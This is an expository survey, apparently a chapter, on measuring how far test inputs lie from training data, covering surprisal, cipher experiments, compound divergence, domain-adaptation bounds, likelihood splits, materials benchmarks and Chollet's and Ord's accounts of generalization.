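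If the corpus is just the apple training problem, "apples" has a probability of 1 after "how many", because "how many" occurs once and "apples" follows it. In item 3, "7" has a probability of 0 after "Ann has". A single zero makes the probability of the whole text zero, so anyone using the formula needs a rule for handling zeros.

In that study, 26 professional writers judged expressions in stories by people and language models. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, sensible and suited to the context. About 91 percent of the quarter that this method rated least probable were not creative. For example, a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", from a story by GPT-5, was improbable but made no sense in context. "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human author, was judged creative by a writer although it consists of very common word sequences. The 91 percent overstates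 the measure's weakness, because only 7 percent of all ratings marked an expression as novel. Improbable expressions were still more likely to be creative than probable ones.

A language model can also supply the probabilities. The surprisal of a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it after the preceding words. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in a million has 19.9 bits. In "Ann has 3 bags with 4 medlars each", the name of an old-fashioned fruit greatly raises the surprisal of the sentence but doesn't change the arithmetic problem, so a rare input is not necessarily far from the training data.

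### How probability affects accuracy

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, so the probability of the message shouldn't matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that it would matter for language models, because these models learn by predicting text. They took news sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and changed some words to make the sentences less probable ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They then shuffled the words to make the sentences very improbable ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the most probable sentences and 13 percent of the least probable ones.

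Their explanation uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, only one output would fit the input, and P(output) would not matter. But suppose that an imperfect decoding favors the correct but unusual sentence over an ordinary one by 9 to 1. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times more common, it is still the more probable output, by 100 to 9. In one case, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." instead of the correct decoding, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

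The probability of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead of decoding them, its accuracy was 21 percent for probable sentences and 11 percent for improbable ones. The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

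In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same researchers (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The model's accuracy on the cipher was 47 percent for the least probable answers and 92 percent for the most probable, and it tended to use more tokens on improbable answers. The effect of task frequency almost disappeared, but it returned on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

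Those models are now far behind the best ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Later tests give less direct evidence of related patterns. Musawi and Lu (*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 25 English texts and 25 texts made of random nonsense words. With a shift of 3, the best-known version of the cipher, it decoded all of the English texts and 28 percent of the nonsense ones. With a shift of 9, the figures were 68 and 32 percent. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorized the encoded forms of common English words. McCoy and colleagues' account fits these results equally well, since nonsense words are improbable outputs.

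*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way of generating better task instructions, which helped most on ciphers with uncommon shifts. Evidently, the models had failed on some of these ciphers by not applying a procedure they could carry out with better guidance. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5 used more tokens and was less accurate on short programs in an unconventional form than on programs in the standard form. A larger token budget didn't close the accuracy gap.

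### Rare words and familiar grammar

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) found that rare words do little harm to judgments of grammar, although the cipher tests might suggest that improbable text always causes trouble. Each test item is a pair of sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. White and Arase generated 67,000 pairs with common words and as many with rare words, as in "The jockeys antagonize this reformist", plus an intermediate set. The common words occur at least three times per million words of text, and the rare ones at most about once in six million.

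Rare words made the sentences much less probable. The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest, which is a 13-fold drop in probability per word if the logarithms are natural. But accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points in the seven base models, including two from the recent Gemma 4 family. The largest drop was in Gemma-4-31B, from 78.6 to 76.0 percent.

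These results probably differ from those of the cipher tests because both sentences in a pair contain nearly the same rare words, so the penalty for rarity mostly cancels out. In the cipher tests, the model has to produce the improbable text itself. The remaining losses were largest where the answer depended on knowing a particular word. For example, "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical but the same sentence with "lolled" isn't, and to see this a model has to know that people can lug something but can't loll it. The typical change was close to zero where the answer depended on the form of a word, as with "this" and "these".

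Word frequency can also make a measure of novelty look better than it is. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, studied 15,155 metaphorical words that people had rated for novelty. They compared the ratings with each word's surprisal in context and with its frequency in English, which ignores context. Rarer words had higher novelty ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.66, whereas surprisal under the smallest Pythia model reached 0.45 by the end of training, and larger models did worse.

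Surprisal came closest to predicting the human ratings as well as frequency did after only 128 training steps, when its correlation with the ratings was 0.62. Its correlation with word frequency in the training data was then 0.95, so the model had learned little besides which words are common. Choosing the model whose surprisal best matched the ratings would therefore mean choosing one that had mostly learned word frequency. The ratings may have the same weakness, since people may call a metaphor novel partly because the word is unusual. But a novel metaphor doesn't need a rare word, as "the arrested water" shows.

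### Signals inside the model

The measures so far compare texts or use a model's output probabilities. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity instead. At each token, a layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild x from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The reconstruction is Dz, where z lists the strengths of the active features and D is a table of numbers that the autoencoder learns.

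Suresh and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to be hard to reconstruct, to activate features that are rarely active, or both. Their energy score adds the two signs together:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

In the first term, s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, so an error twice the median contributes 2. In the second term, pᵢ is the share of training examples in which feature i is active. A feature with strength 0.5 that is active in 1 percent of them contributes 0.5 × log 99 ≈ 2.3, and a feature that is active in half of them contributes 0.

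To test the score on inputs whose unfamiliarity they could control, they trained a small model that read text one character at a time on simple stories written by GPT-4, which contain almost no spelling mistakes. They then misspelled a growing share of the words in other stories from the same collection. The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and with every word misspelled it was nearly 30 percent higher than in clean text. With half the words misspelled, the average energy score was 568.7, compared with 527.9 for the same text without mistakes. This is good evidence that inputs pass continuously from familiar to unfamiliar, at least for one kind of change in one small model.

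Suresh and colleagues also added spelling mistakes to MMLU questions. With mistakes in 5 percent of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1 to 74.9 percent for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3 to 86.5 percent for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell even though most of its reasoning indicated that it had detected the mistakes. The drops were somewhat smaller on a version of MMLU designed to be free of contamination, so part of the loss may come from misspelled questions no longer matching copies in the training data.

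In Llama, as in the small model, more features were active when the input contained more mistakes. But Llama processes tokens rather than characters, and a misspelled word often splits into more tokens, which could by itself activate more features. Suresh and colleagues could measure only accuracy for the two OpenAI models, because counting active features requires access to a model's internals.

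The energy score had almost no correlation (below 0.09 in absolute value) with two established signs of unfamiliar input. Entropy measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the average, relative to the usual spread. The lack of correlation suggests that the energy score measures something different from either. It was still useful for choosing training data. After further training on the misspelled texts with the highest energy scores, the small model read misspelled text better than after training on those with the lowest scores or on texts chosen by either of the other measures.

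A high energy score indicates that the text is unfamiliar to the model, but not necessarily that the task is new. A misspelled question, for example, still counts as the same question when judging generalization.

### Different verdicts on the apple problems

The table compares three measures on the apple problems, the problem with medlars in place of apples, and the version with shuffled words. The reference corpus is the training problem about Ann. The last column uses an embedding that counts the multiplications, additions and subtractions in the solution.

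| Test problem | What differs | Unseen 2-grams | Distance by word counts | Distance by operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | Punctuation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Item 2 | Wording | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Item 3 | Numbers | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Item 4 | Story and numbers | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Item 5 | A second operation | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Item 6 | The meaning of "times" | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
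| Medlars | A rare word | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | Word order | 1.00 | 0.00 | – |

The shuffled problem is the most novel text by 2-grams, but it matches the training problem perfectly by word counts, which ignore order. Word counts also place item 4 farthest from the training problem, although a single multiplication solves both, and place item 5 as close as item 3 despite its extra step. Counting the operations in each solution reverses this ranking, but somebody has to solve each problem first, and the method can't assign a distance to the shuffled text. Neural embeddings are less crude than word counts, but they still depend on what their designers trained them to treat as similar.

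A language model trained on ordinary English would probably give the shuffled version the lowest probability. It would also give the medlars a lower probability than the new numbers in item 3, although only the new numbers change the answer.

A lookup program would get item 1, item 2 and the medlars right and items 3 to 6 wrong, but no threshold in any of the three columns separates these two groups. Item 2 scores higher than item 3 by 2-grams and by word counts, and the same by operations.

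## Measuring how far a test set lies from the training set

A test set can differ from the training data even when every item in it is familiar. Suppose 99 percent of the training problems are additions and 1 percent are divisions, and the test consists only of divisions. Each test problem may closely resemble a training problem, but a system with so little practice at division will probably do worse on this test than on one with the same mix of problems as the training data. Describing this kind of difference requires comparing how often each kind of item occurs in the two sets.

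### Divergences and the domain adaptation bound

A divergence is a number that measures how much two distributions differ, and it is 0 when they are the same. One of the simplest is the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|,

where p and q are the probabilities of an outcome under the training and test distributions, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If the training problems are 50 percent additions, 40 percent multiplications and 10 percent divisions, and the test problems are 20, 40 and 40 percent, then TV = ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. This is also the largest difference in probability for any group of outcomes, in this case the divisions.

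Total variation (TV) distance does not account for how similar problems are to each other. If each problem counts as a separate outcome and the training and test distributions share no problems, TV is 1, its maximum, whether the test problems are paraphrases of training problems or come from a different subject.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), count only the differences that could matter to the rules a system is able to learn. Take two such rules, each of which sorts inputs into two classes, and compare how often they disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on test inputs. Let D be the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of rules. Then

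test error ≤ training error + D + λ,

where λ is the error of the best single rule for both distributions, adding its error on one to its error on the other. (Training error here means the error over the whole training distribution, not just on the examples the system saw.)

The proof compares the learned rule with that best single rule. The learned rule's test error is at most the best rule's test error plus the rate at which the two disagree on test inputs. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement on training inputs. They can disagree on a training input only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these steps gives the bound.

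λ covers cases in which the right answer changes. A rule that sees only the sentence "it doesn't run" can't be right about both software and mascara, so λ is large for that pair of sources however similar the wording of the reviews is.

The bound is usually too loose to predict a score. With a training error of 3 percent, D = 0.40 and λ = 0.05, the test error could be anywhere from 0 to 48 percent. D is also often close to 1 for large neural networks, because it depends on the worst pair of rules. Suppose that every test photograph has a thin red border and no training photograph does. A flexible network could learn a rule that ignores the border, or one that gives the opposite answer whenever there is a border. These rules agree on every training photograph and disagree on every test photograph, so D = 1 and the bound allows any error, although the border has nothing to do with cats and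 dogs. Calculating λ requires the right answers for the test distribution, which developers often don't have. Since the bound is an upper limit, a large divergence doesn't imply a large error.

### Atoms and compounds

A divergence may predict accuracy better if it counts the parts that examples are built from. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes atoms, the basic parts, from compounds, the ways of combining them. Suppose a system trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" The atoms are the same in training and test, but the compounds are new.

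To compare frequencies, they use the Chernoff coefficient,

C = Σ p^α q^(1−α),

where p is the share of an atom or compound in the training set, q is its share in the test set, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The divergence is 1 − C. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1, because they consider it more important whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether it is equally common in both sets.

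The table works through an invented example with three compounds.

| Compound | Training share p | Test share q | p^0.1 q^0.9 | p^0.5 q^0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed [film]? | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.300 |
| Who produced [film]? | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.502 | 0.245 |
| Did [person] direct [film]? | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | | | 0.626 | 0.545 |
| Divergence, 1 − C | | | 0.374 | 0.455 |

With α = 0.1, the divergence of 0.374 is not far above 0.30, the share of the test set made up of a compound that never occurs in training. The divergence approaches that share as α approaches 0. If one in a thousand training examples were switched from the first compound to the missing one, the divergence would fall from 0.374 to 0.204 with α = 0.1, but only from 0.455 to 0.438 with α = 0.5.

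Keysers and colleagues applied this to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies that they generated from 443 grammar and similar rules. The task is to translate each question into a database query. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are combinations of rules, weighted to avoid double-counting combinations that nearly always occur inside a larger one. A program assigned questions to the training and test sets one at a time, keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02 while moving compound divergence toward a chosen value. They did the same with SCAN, an older and simpler set of commands, such as "turn left twice and jump", that a model must translate into a sequence of actions.

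The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three kinds of network trained from scratch on each split. The splits are either random or have the highest compound divergence achieved, about 0.7.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, highest divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, highest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
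| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

Accuracy fell steadily between these extremes on CFQ. On SCAN it stayed near 100 percent until the divergence reached about 0.2, and then fell. Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy (R²), while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11 to 22 percent. The most common mistake was to leave something out. For example, the best network ignored "female" in a question about which female Spanish film producer was somebody's spouse.

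The measure can also identify splits that sound harder than they are. In one CFQ split, no query pattern in the test set occurs in training once names and properties are replaced with placeholders. The split's compound divergence is only 0.008 because the new patterns consist almost entirely of familiar combinations.

But compound divergence predicted average accuracy much better than it predicted accuracy on a particular split. The three CFQ splits with the highest divergence all have values between 0.69 and 0.71. The networks scored between 29 and 37 percent on one of them and, given the averages in the table, must have scored below 10 percent on average on the other two. These were small networks from 2019, trained only on the training set, so the percentages don't carry over to current language models.

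### Higher divergence with higher accuracy

In September 2026, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo found the opposite relationship with the same measure in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They wanted to explain why small Transformers learn to use a known word in a new position more easily than a known phrase structure. They suspected that the training sets contained hundreds of nouns but only two or three kinds of noun phrase. By type diversity they mean the number of different ways that expressions of a given type are built in the training data. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way of building a noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" counts as another.

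They first tested this on COGS, a set of sentences that a model must translate into logical formulas. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training but as subjects in the test, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." The researchers added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data but never the tested combination. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

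| Added to the training data | Accuracy on the new subjects, percent |
|---|---|
| Nothing new in structure | 1.7 |
| Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone", as subjects | 6.2 |
| The same kind of phrase as objects | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 |

The first row already includes 60 percent more sentences than the original data, made by swapping words, so the gains aren't simply due to a larger training set. The verb tenses add no diversity to noun phrases, and the small gain from adding them is well within the variation between training runs. The jump in the last row is harder to interpret because the invented phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", have the same form as "the dog on a deck". This close resemblance may have helped as much as diversity did.

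A larger experiment with SCAN separated the factors better. Moisio and colleagues made 120 training sets of roughly equal size, trained 14 models on each, and used the same test throughout. In one part of the test, the word "jump", which occurs only by itself in training, appears inside longer commands. The models got 3 percent of these commands right when the only addition to the training data was ten invented verbs, and 93 percent when it was 90. Adding new phrase structures had a similar effect on tests of a new phrase structure. In both cases, accuracy rose with compound divergence (correlations of 0.94 and 0.96).

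Keysers and colleagues divided one pool of questions so that the training set contained fewer and fewer of the combinations in the test, whereas Moisio and colleagues kept the test fixed and added expressions to the training data. Compound divergence goes up in both cases because it compares each combination's share in the training set with its share in the test set, regardless of why they differ.

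To see how this happens in the three-compound example, suppose that other compounds, none of which occur in the test, are added until they make up half of the training set. This halves every p in the table, so C is multiplied by 0.5^0.1, or 0.933, and the divergence rises from 0.374 to 0.416. If the additions make up 90 percent of the training set, the divergence rises to 0.503. The test hasn't changed, and the training set still contains the same useful compounds, along with many others from which a model might learn how such expressions work in general.

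This refutes the general idea that compound divergence captures what makes a test hard. It doesn't refute the method Keysers and colleagues recommend, which requires atom divergence to stay at or below 0.02, because the new verbs in the SCAN experiment are new atoms and so raised atom divergence too. Setting α to 0 wouldn't solve the problem. The divergence would no longer rise when somebody adds unrelated compounds to the training data, but it wouldn't fall either, so it wouldn't reflect the improvement from 3 to 93 percent. Anyone reporting a divergence therefore has to describe how the split was made, and in particular whether the training set or the test set changed.

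### Chains of reasoning in small models

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, propose that this works only to the extent that test questions resemble the training data. They give a bound based on total variation. If every answer counts as simply right or wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

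test error ≤ training error + 2 TV + √(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where training error is the share of wrong answers on the n training examples.

The bound allows any error once TV reaches 0.5, although this could be improved by replacing 2 TV with TV, since the argument still works. More seriously, the square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't hold for examples the system has learned from. A lookup program has a training error of 0, so with TV = 0 and a large n the formula would wrongly imply that it also does well on new questions. The formula is sound if the error is measured on held-out examples instead.

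The experiments are more informative than the bound. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on an artificial task with strings of letters, so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. Operation F1 shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Operation F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each question gives a string and two operations, and the model must write the intermediate string and then the answer. The table shows how the models did when the operations in the test differed from those in training. BLEU measures the overlap with the correct output and is 1 for a perfect match.

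| Operations in the test | Example of training → test | Completely correct, percent | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same combination | F1 F1 → F1 F1 | 100.00 | 1.00 |
| New combination of known operations | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 → F2 F2 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| One unknown operation | F1 F1 → F1 F2 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Only unknown operations | F1 F1 → F2 F2 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

BLEU falls as the test moves further from the training data, but total variation is 1 in each of the last three rows, because none of their test questions can occur in training. To rank these cases, Zhao and colleagues use a separate score that adds points for each new letter, operation and combination. They prove that success falls exponentially with this score, but they assume that every new element multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, which is nearly the same claim.

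We can learn little about reasoning from the zeros in the last two rows, because neither a model nor a person could work out that F2 means "move the first letter to the end" without having seen the symbol before. The second row is a fair test, because the models had seen F2 in both positions, but never twice in the same question. On that test, they wrote the correct intermediate string every time and then almost always gave a wrong answer.

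The researchers also found correct answers with incorrect steps. When models trained only on F1 followed by F2 were tested on the reverse order, they got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong, because they still applied F1 first. The answers were right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order (APPL becomes CCYN). When the researchers replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string, for which the order does matter, accuracy on the answers dropped to zero. A correct answer therefore isn't enough to show that a model followed the procedure.

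The other changes concerned length and format. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained only on one-step questions failed on two-step questions, and vice versa. Random changes to the question also reduced accuracy, more so in the string or the operations than in the rest of the question. Inserting symbols reduced it the most.

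Models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly, as did two existing language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The two existing models gave random answers until the researchers finetuned them on the task. Because they learned the task from a narrow artificial dataset, the results show how large models respond to narrow training but don't measure how far they generalize from their ordinary training.

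Small models are useful here because their training data are completely known, so researchers can attribute a failure to a particular gap. Experiments on them can also show that a mechanism exists, such as continuing in a familiar order, but not how often a large model relies on it. The results of Moisio and colleagues give a reason for caution, since their models also scored near zero when the training data had few constructions of the relevant kind and did well when there were dozens. Zhao and colleagues, who used two or three operations, found that a model quickly learned a missing combination after they added examples of it amounting to about 0.015 percent of the data. The word "mirage" in their title fits these small models better than the models that now solve open problems in mathematics. Nobody outside the companies can measure how far those problems lie from the models' training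 data.

### Splits built by likelihood

Compound divergence requires a grammar that breaks every example into parts, and ordinary text doesn't come with one. In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) used a language model instead. They had GPT-2 assign a probability to every input in a dataset, then put the least probable inputs in the test set and the rest in the training set. They divided the data into three parts and, to score each part, finetuned GPT-2 on the other two, so that it never scored text it had been finetuned on.

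Compared with random splits, the error rate rose by 59 percent on Spider (translating questions into database queries), 93 percent on SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), and 33 percent on BoolQ (answering yes-or-no questions about short passages). These increases are relative, so the 33 percent on BoolQ corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 84.4 to 79.3 percent.

For Spider, they compared several ways of splitting the same data. The table shows the accuracy of T5-base, a language model of that period.

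| How the test examples were chosen | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| At random | 78.6 |
| Least probable among inputs of similar length | 71.3 |
| To maximize compound divergence | 66.2 |
| Least probable | 66.0 |
| New query templates | 60.1 |
| Longest questions | 50.0 |

Longer texts are nearly always less probable, so about two-fifths of the effect of low probability disappears when inputs of similar length are compared. Splitting by length also gives the hardest test here, but differences in length explained little on CFQ, so the ranking of distance measures depends on the dataset. Scores also depend on which model assigns the probabilities, with T5-base scoring 66.0 percent when GPT-2 medium assigned them and 61.8 percent when GPT-2 large did.

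Godbole and Jia don't consider any of their test examples truly out-of-distribution, since the same people collected them all in the same way. Their splits test whether a model can handle the rarer examples from a single source. This claim is modest, and anyone with the dataset and the scoring model can check it.

### Labels that don't guarantee distance

Many studies remove a category from the training data, test the model on it, and call this an out-of-distribution test. In materials science, the category might be all compounds containing a particular element. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 such tests on three large databases. The models mostly predicted formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements. The researchers scored the predictions by R²,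 which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones.

Most of the tests were easy. When the researchers left out one element at a time, the neural network ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85 percent of the tests, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68 percent. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions, and some of their low scores came from a consistent error. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were too high, but their correlation with the true values was 0.9, so they were still useful for ranking materials.

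To see why, Li and colleagues reduced each model's internal representation of the materials to a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. They counted a test material as outside the training region if this density was below a fixed threshold.

| Left out of training | Share of test materials outside the training region, percent |
|---|---|
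| Compounds with any element from the fifth period | 7 |
| Structures with five or more elements | 8 |
| Magnesium compounds | 24 |
| Oxygen compounds | 87 |

The magnesium and oxygen tests are both labeled "unseen element", but their materials lie at very different distances from the training data. Within the oxygen test, R² was close to 0 for materials outside the region that the training data cover and above 0.9 for the few inside it. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues presented success on structures with five or more elements as emergent generalization. Li and colleagues consider it interpolation, because 92 percent of these structures lie inside the training region.

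An element missing from the training set can still have properties similar to those of elements in it. ALIGNN describes elements by attributes such as their group in the periodic table and their electronegativity, so a missing element lies between its neighbors. A language model that read descriptions of the crystals and treated an element's name as just another token did well on random splits but did worst in most of the tests with a missing element. Categories based on crystal symmetry also fail to separate similar crystals. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one that officially isn't cubic, so removing all cubic crystals leaves many near-duplicates in the training data.

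The effect of adding training data also depended on distance. For structures with five or more elements, the error fell as the training set grew. But for hydrogen compounds in the largest database, the error rose about fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million structures.

The map measures distance only roughly. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts distances, researchers must choose the threshold, and some materials inside the training region still had large errors. A representation taken from the trained network also isn't independent of the network's performance, since the network may place a material near familiar ones because it has learned to handle both. But the result for the fifth period relied on fixed chemical and structural descriptors, which don't have this problem.

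The *MOOD* benchmark (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, November 2026) gives further reason to distrust the labels. The researchers split materials into two groups by each of 15 rules, such as whether they contain oxygen or have a cubic crystal structure, and tested how well four kinds of network predicted five properties. They always trained on the larger group and called the smaller one out-of-distribution. The error was higher on the smaller group in only 153 of the 264 resulting settings, or 58 percent. For example, when ALIGNN predicted how strongly materials bend light, its average error was 0.50 on held-out materials from the larger group and 0.16 on perovskites, the supposedly unfamiliar group.

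The count of 153 needs some caution because some of the benchmark's figures conflict. The stated definitions of "cubic" and "high symmetry" select the same crystals. Yet ALIGNN's error in predicting stiffness under shear rose by 75 percent on the left-out "cubic" group and fell slightly on the left-out "high symmetry" group. At least one of these splits probably doesn't match its label.

The researchers also tested 15 detectors designed to recognize unfamiliar materials from a network's embeddings, some of them using nearest-neighbor distances. In random pairs of one familiar and one supposedly unfamiliar material, the best detector gave the unfamiliar one the higher score only 53 percent of the time on average, against 50 percent for guessing. When the network did make larger errors on the left-out group, though, the detectors based on distance or density tended to work better the more the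 error increased. The detectors may therefore have done poorly partly because some materials labeled unfamiliar were not really different from the training data.

### Categories and models trained on the web

When a model is trained on a large part of the web, even finding a category to leave out is hard. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that defining out-of-distribution inputs by category makes no sense for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The traditional method requires a complete list of the categories in the training data, so that testers can choose something outside it. But these models learn from images with free-form captions, which don't sort the images into a fixed set of categories with sharp boundaries, and most developers don't release the data. Collecting pictures of very rare things doesn't help, because nobody can verify that the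 model hasn't seen them, and the pictures may have little to do with ordinary use.

Lin and colleagues propose to ask how well the training covered an object instead of whether it occurred. They count an object as out-of-distribution if it is in the picture but has little to do with the main scene, or if it appears in an unusual form. To find such objects, they use models that score how well an image x and a description c fit together. Under ideal training, this score rises with

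log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))],

which is high when the image and the description occur together much more often than they would by chance. Objects with unexpectedly low scores become candidates, and people check them. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about such objects, and the ten vision-language models they tested did noticeably worse on these than on ordinary ones, even though the categories themselves are common.

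Scoring objects with models treats novelty as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no category, but the scores depend on which models are used. An object may get a low score because it was rare in training, or because it is small, blurred or half hidden and would be hard to recognize however often it had appeared. If the vision-language models under test resemble the scoring models, their lower accuracy on low-scoring objects is partly a result of how those objects were selected.

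## Kinds of novelty and the limits of a single scale

Item 2 of the apple problems rewords the training problem, and item 5 adds a second operation to it. A system that fails on item 2 has trouble with English, while one that fails only on item 5 has trouble with arithmetic. A distance measure scores both items on a single scale of novelty, so it doesn't show this difference. Several researchers have therefore sorted novelty by kind, and there is also a more general argument that no single scale can be right for every purpose.

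### Levels of generalization

In 2019 François Chollet graded generalization by how well a system's training examples and developers had prepared it for a situation. Local generalization is success on new examples of a known task, from a source that the training data cover densely. A spam filter that recognizes tomorrow's spam generalizes locally. Broad generalization is success across a wide category of tasks, including situations the developers didn't foresee, without further help from them. One of his examples is a household robot that can make a cup of coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalization is success on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The only examples he could give were humans and possibly other animals.

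An input doesn't belong to a higher level just because it is rare. A spam message full of rare words may lie far from every training message, but recognizing it is still the same task. The levels also depend on what the developers knew. If they foresaw a situation and wrote code for it, Chollet credits the success to them rather than to the system's ability to generalize.

*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) turns part of this ladder into a graded test. It uses a family of artificial worlds governed by combinations of rules, and a test's difficulty depends on how many rules are held out and which ones. The paper classes its first three levels as local generalization and the fourth as a small step toward broad generalization.

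Chollet also proposed a measure of generalization difficulty. Take the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training problems, and the shortest program that reaches a required score on the test problems. The difficulty is

GD = K(test program | training program) / K(test program).

K(test program) is the length of the test program, and K(test program | training program) is how much code a programmer would still have to write if they could reuse the training program. GD is 0 if the training program already solves the test, and close to 1 if it doesn't help.

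If the problem about Ann's 3 bags is the only word problem in the training data, the shortest program that solves it just prints 12. That program doesn't help with item 3, which has new numbers, so the difficulty of item 3 is close to 1. If the training data instead contain several dozen problems worded like Ann's, with various numbers from 2 to 9, the shortest program multiplies the two numbers, because listing all the answers takes more code. The difficulty of item 3 then falls to about 0. The difficulty of item 5 is in between, because the program can reuse the multiplication but still needs a subtraction. The distance by word counts from item 3 to the nearest training problem only falls from 0.15 to 0.08, if one of the added problems has 7 bags or 6 apples in each.

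So generalization difficulty reflects what can be learned from the training data as a whole, unlike the distance to the nearest example. But it is hard to use in practice, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, and the programming language can affect which of two short programs is shorter.

### Between, beyond and off the line

Chollet's levels don't describe the direction in which an input departs from the training data. Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) describes that direction geometrically. Suppose each input is a point in a plane, and the training points are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), which lie on one line. Predicting the output at (2.5, 0), between two training points, is interpolation. Predicting it at (5, 0), farther along the same line, is extrapolation. Predicting it at (2, 1), which is off the line, is what Ord calls hyperpolation.

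The convex hull separates interpolation from extrapolation. To separate extrapolation from hyperpolation, Ord uses the affine hull, which consists of weighted averages whose weights add up to 1 but may be negative. For example,

(5, 0) = −1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (3, 0),

so (5, 0) is in the affine hull of the training points. No choice of weights gives (2, 1), because the second number of every training point is 0.

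It may seem impossible to predict anything in a direction in which the data never vary. Ord's main example is a curve with the formula f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)). If the observations all come from the line y = 20, one can read the 400 as y², which gives

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²)).

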